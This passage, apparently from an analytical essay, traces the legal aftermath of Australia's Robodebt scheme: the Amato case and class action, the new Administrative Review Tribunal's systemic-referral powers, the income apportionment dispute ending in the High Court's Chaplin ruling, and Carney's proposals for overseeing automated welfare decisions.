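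Legal aid commissions, welfare rights groups and the free legal services of large law firms had not mounted a court challenge either. Carney partly excused them because few people left the tribunal with a debt still to fight in court, as Butt had foreseen. Many people also have good reasons not to become a test case, and welfare rights groups risked their funding if they campaigned too openly. Even so, he thought the commissions and the firms had "blotted their copybook". In his 2026 article, he also mentions government directions barring legal aid commissions from public-interest litigation, and warns that nothing in law prevents a future government from bringing them back.

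### Amato and the class action

Victoria Legal Aid eventually brought two Federal Court challenges, one of which was Deanna Amato's case. Its counsel was Peter Hanks, the barrister who had criticised the scheme in 2017. According to Carney, even they did not know the finer details of how the scheme worked.

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. On 27 November Justice Davies made orders in Amato's favour, with the government's consent. Under those orders, the decision to raise a debt was legally "irrational" because averaging had left the decision-maker with no probative evidence of one. Because the government consented, the court, like Carney in 2017, heard no defence of averaging.

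Carney's rulings themselves came out through Senate estimates, the hearings in which senators question officials about their departments' spending.

Recipients also brought a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. In his 2021 judgment on the settlement, Justice Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". He said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed with them, by appealing so that a court could settle the question. But an appeal could have taken a year or more, and the department would have had to stop raising debts in the meantime to prevent most of the harm.

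By Carney's figures, the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a later settlement that included $475 million in compensation and took the total cost to about $2.4 billion.

### The new tribunal's powers

Five of the Royal Commission's recommendations (20.1 to 20.5) dealt with tribunal decisions. The first three concerned how departments handled those decisions, and included a system for alerting the head of Social Services to significant ones. The Commission also recommended that the AAT's replacement publish first-instance social security decisions that reached significant conclusions of law or had implications for policy (20.4), and that the government revive the Administrative Review Council (20.5). The council had monitored federal administrative law until it lost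 its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was starting.

The Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. Kyrou, in his speech on the bill that created it, picked out five changes that bear on Robodebt:

- The tribunal must publish a decision if its president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy or administration.
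- It can compel an agency to attend a hearing. In 2017 Carney could only require written submissions.
- The president can send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three senior members, where both sides must take part. Other members, unless they are judges, must have regard to the panel's guidance decisions in similar cases.
- The president must inform ministers, agencies and the Council of systemic issues in the tribunal's caseload. A later provision gives the minister or agency three months to tell the Council what it is doing about them.
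- The Council is back, with the power to inquire into such issues.

Kyrou said he would like to think that a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt no later than March 2017. In his account, a senior member would have passed Carney's first ruling to the president. Staff would have looked for the next case on averaging, and the president would have sent it to the panel. The department would have had to appear and defend the method, and the president would have had to publish the result.

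He also saw that the department could have avoided a ruling on averaging by offering the applicant a favourable settlement, because the panel would then probably have made an order by consent. Kyrou answered that the president could have alerted ministers and the Council at the same time, and that a settlement with one applicant would not have undone that warning.

This is convincing about publicity, which the department's lawyer feared in May 2018, but less convincing about the result. Two ministers had heard in early 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead without one. Carney points out that an agency may miss the three-month deadline or fail to fix the problem.

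### How few debts reached the tribunal

Carney largely accepts that the reforms have stopped the government gaming the system by not appealing. In his 2026 article he calls the old practice "palpably by design", but the documents show that motive in only one case. He has a smaller worry about the replacement tribunal, whose second tier no longer hears social security cases in public. Openness now depends on how the tribunal uses its power to publish decisions. It finalised 4,358 social security cases between October 2024 and June 2025, and by the end of July 2025 it had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier social security decisions.

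Carney's main objection is that a tribunal can correct only the cases brought to it. He calculated that one unlawful debt in every 2,000 reached the AAT. In the lecture, he said that relying on individual review to deal with a mass error was like fighting a grasshopper plague by "knocking off individual locusts with a child's pop gun".

The Royal Commission's counts give a somewhat higher rate. It counted 545 first-tier decisions that rejected or accepted averaging, which is about one for every 1,460 of the 794,000 debts, or about one for every 965 of the 526,000 people. Carney worked from a list compiled by the Royal Commission's staff. The department had not labelled Robodebt cases, so finding them meant searching files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. A different period or definition could explain the difference between the rates. On any of these figures the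 share is about 0.1 per cent or less, and nobody knows how many people gave up at internal review.

However, Kyrou's account does not depend on a large number of cases. One ruling in March 2017 was enough to expose the flaw, and under the new law one ruling could start a referral. The disagreement is about whether that one case will arise, and how much damage an automated system will do first.

Carney's best evidence comes from another welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. In April 2022 Parliament made the cancellation of payments discretionary, but the responsible department did not change its automated system to match. After recognising the problem, the department took ten months to pause the penalties. The tribunal neither detected the illegality nor referred it, and the Ombudsman reported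 on it in August 2025. Few people had a final decision to challenge, because the system produced only about 50 permanent losses of payment a quarter. In one quarter 194,670 people had a payment suspended, but the tribunal could not review suspensions.

### Income apportionment, the first referral

Kyrou used the new power to report systemic issues within weeks of the tribunal's opening. The report arose from *FTXB*, a case about income apportionment, a practice older than Robodebt. A worker's pay period often overlaps two benefit fortnights. Until December 2020 the law counted income in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it, but payslips rarely showed which days someone had worked. Centrelink therefore assumed when the person had earned the money and divided it between the fortnights accordingly. Carney estimates that this led to 100,000 or more wrong payments,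 some too high and some too low. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) gives the number of recipients whose debts Centrelink had calculated this way as up to three million.

In August 2024 a three-member AAT panel, with Kyrou presiding, ruled that the practice was contrary to law. Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts, reasonably promptly in Carney's view. But the head of Social Services disagreed with the panel's reading of the Act and, according to Kyrou (2026), decided not to apply that reading while an appeal was pending.

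On 16 December 2024 Kyrou sent his notice to the agency, the minister and the Council. He asked whether, until a tribunal decision was overturned, an agency should follow the tribunal's interpretation of the law in later cases or keep using its own. He did not ask them to decide how apportionment should work. His question was close to the problem of non-acquiescence that Carney had described in 2018.

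The Administrative Review Council decided on 31 March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. Seven weeks later, it chose instead to prepare a statement on the broader issue (*Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025*, 2025). It published the statement on 23 June 2026, eighteen months after the notice. According to its *Statement of Position*, an agency that disagrees with a ruling on the law can appeal or ask for a stay, but cannot ignore the ruling.

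Six days earlier, the High Court of Australia had settled the apportionment question in favour of the government's interpretation. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) concerned Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker on a student and youth payment. His employer paid him every Thursday for the previous week's work, and his payslips gave his hours but not which days he worked. Chaplin argued that income could not count at all if nobody could establish when he had earned it. The judges unanimously held that it counted in the benefit fortnight in which he received it.

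The reforms had mixed results in *FTXB*. Social Services disagreed openly, stopped collecting the money and had the courts settle the question, none of which the government did after Carney's rulings. The referral was also quick, but the Council's guidance came too late to affect the dispute. Social Services was right about the law. If it had applied the tribunal's ruling to everyone from August 2024, it would have spent nearly two years using an interpretation that the High Court rejected. That is a fair reason to let an agency wait for its appeal to be decided before applying a ruling, provided that it stops collecting the debts meanwhile.

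*Chaplin* does not make Robodebt lawful, because Chaplin's pay records showed how much he received and when, whereas an annual total from the tax office shows neither for any particular fortnight. The judgment also did not fully uphold the old apportionment practice. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) still describes that practice as unauthorised, which is consistent with the judgment because counting pay when it arrives is different from spreading it over two fortnights. Parliament had already validated the practice retrospectively in 2025, with an exception for Robodebt victims, and set up payments of up to $600 for each affected debt.

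Kyrou's second notice, in 2025, did lead to an inquiry. The notice concerned the automatic use of people's tax refunds to pay off alleged family-benefit debts, without regard to hardship. A tribunal registry employee had noticed the pattern. Both agencies involved maintain that the tribunal has no power to review these deductions, so the notice is some evidence that the new channel can identify problems that individual review cannot fix. The inquiry was still under way in July 2026.

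### Carney's proposals for automated decisions

Carney wants the government to adopt two more of the Royal Commission's recommendations exactly as written. Recommendation 17.1 calls for a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, a plain explanation on departments' websites of how the process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 calls for a body to monitor and audit the systems. Carney would give that body enforcement powers and have it look for harm without waiting for complaints. He also wants agencies to tell people when a computer made or contributed to a decision. Agencies would do this as soon as the information is useful to the person, and again when they explain the right to review.

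In a November 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department asked how to balance transparency against the protection of sensitive information about government systems. Carney thinks this is the wrong question for welfare. He says the government should build its own system, even at greater expense, if no company will sell it one whose workings can be disclosed. He makes a limited exception for software that selects people for fraud investigations. He would not let people seek individual review of their selection, because a human investigator would also have to choose whom to look at, but he thinks the regulator should still check the software for bias.

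He also opposes rules that become stricter as the estimated risk rises, and would regulate by harm instead. An apportionment error of a few dollars a fortnight would have looked like a low risk, though such errors added up to large sums over the years. A regulator with limited staff would still have to decide which systems to examine first, and it is hard to see how it could do that without estimating how likely each one is to cause harm.

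Carney is less keen than many reformers on consultation before a scheme starts. Governments prepare large savings measures in secret, as they did with Robodebt, so he suggests introducing any such scheme as a trial that officials must be willing to change, even if the expected savings shrink.

In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions, but Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be optimistic. From 10 December 2026, amended privacy rules will require privacy policies to disclose when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people, but not to explain how the programs work. The government has also rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, so it could still keep the crucial details of a future scheme secret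 by putting them only in Cabinet papers.
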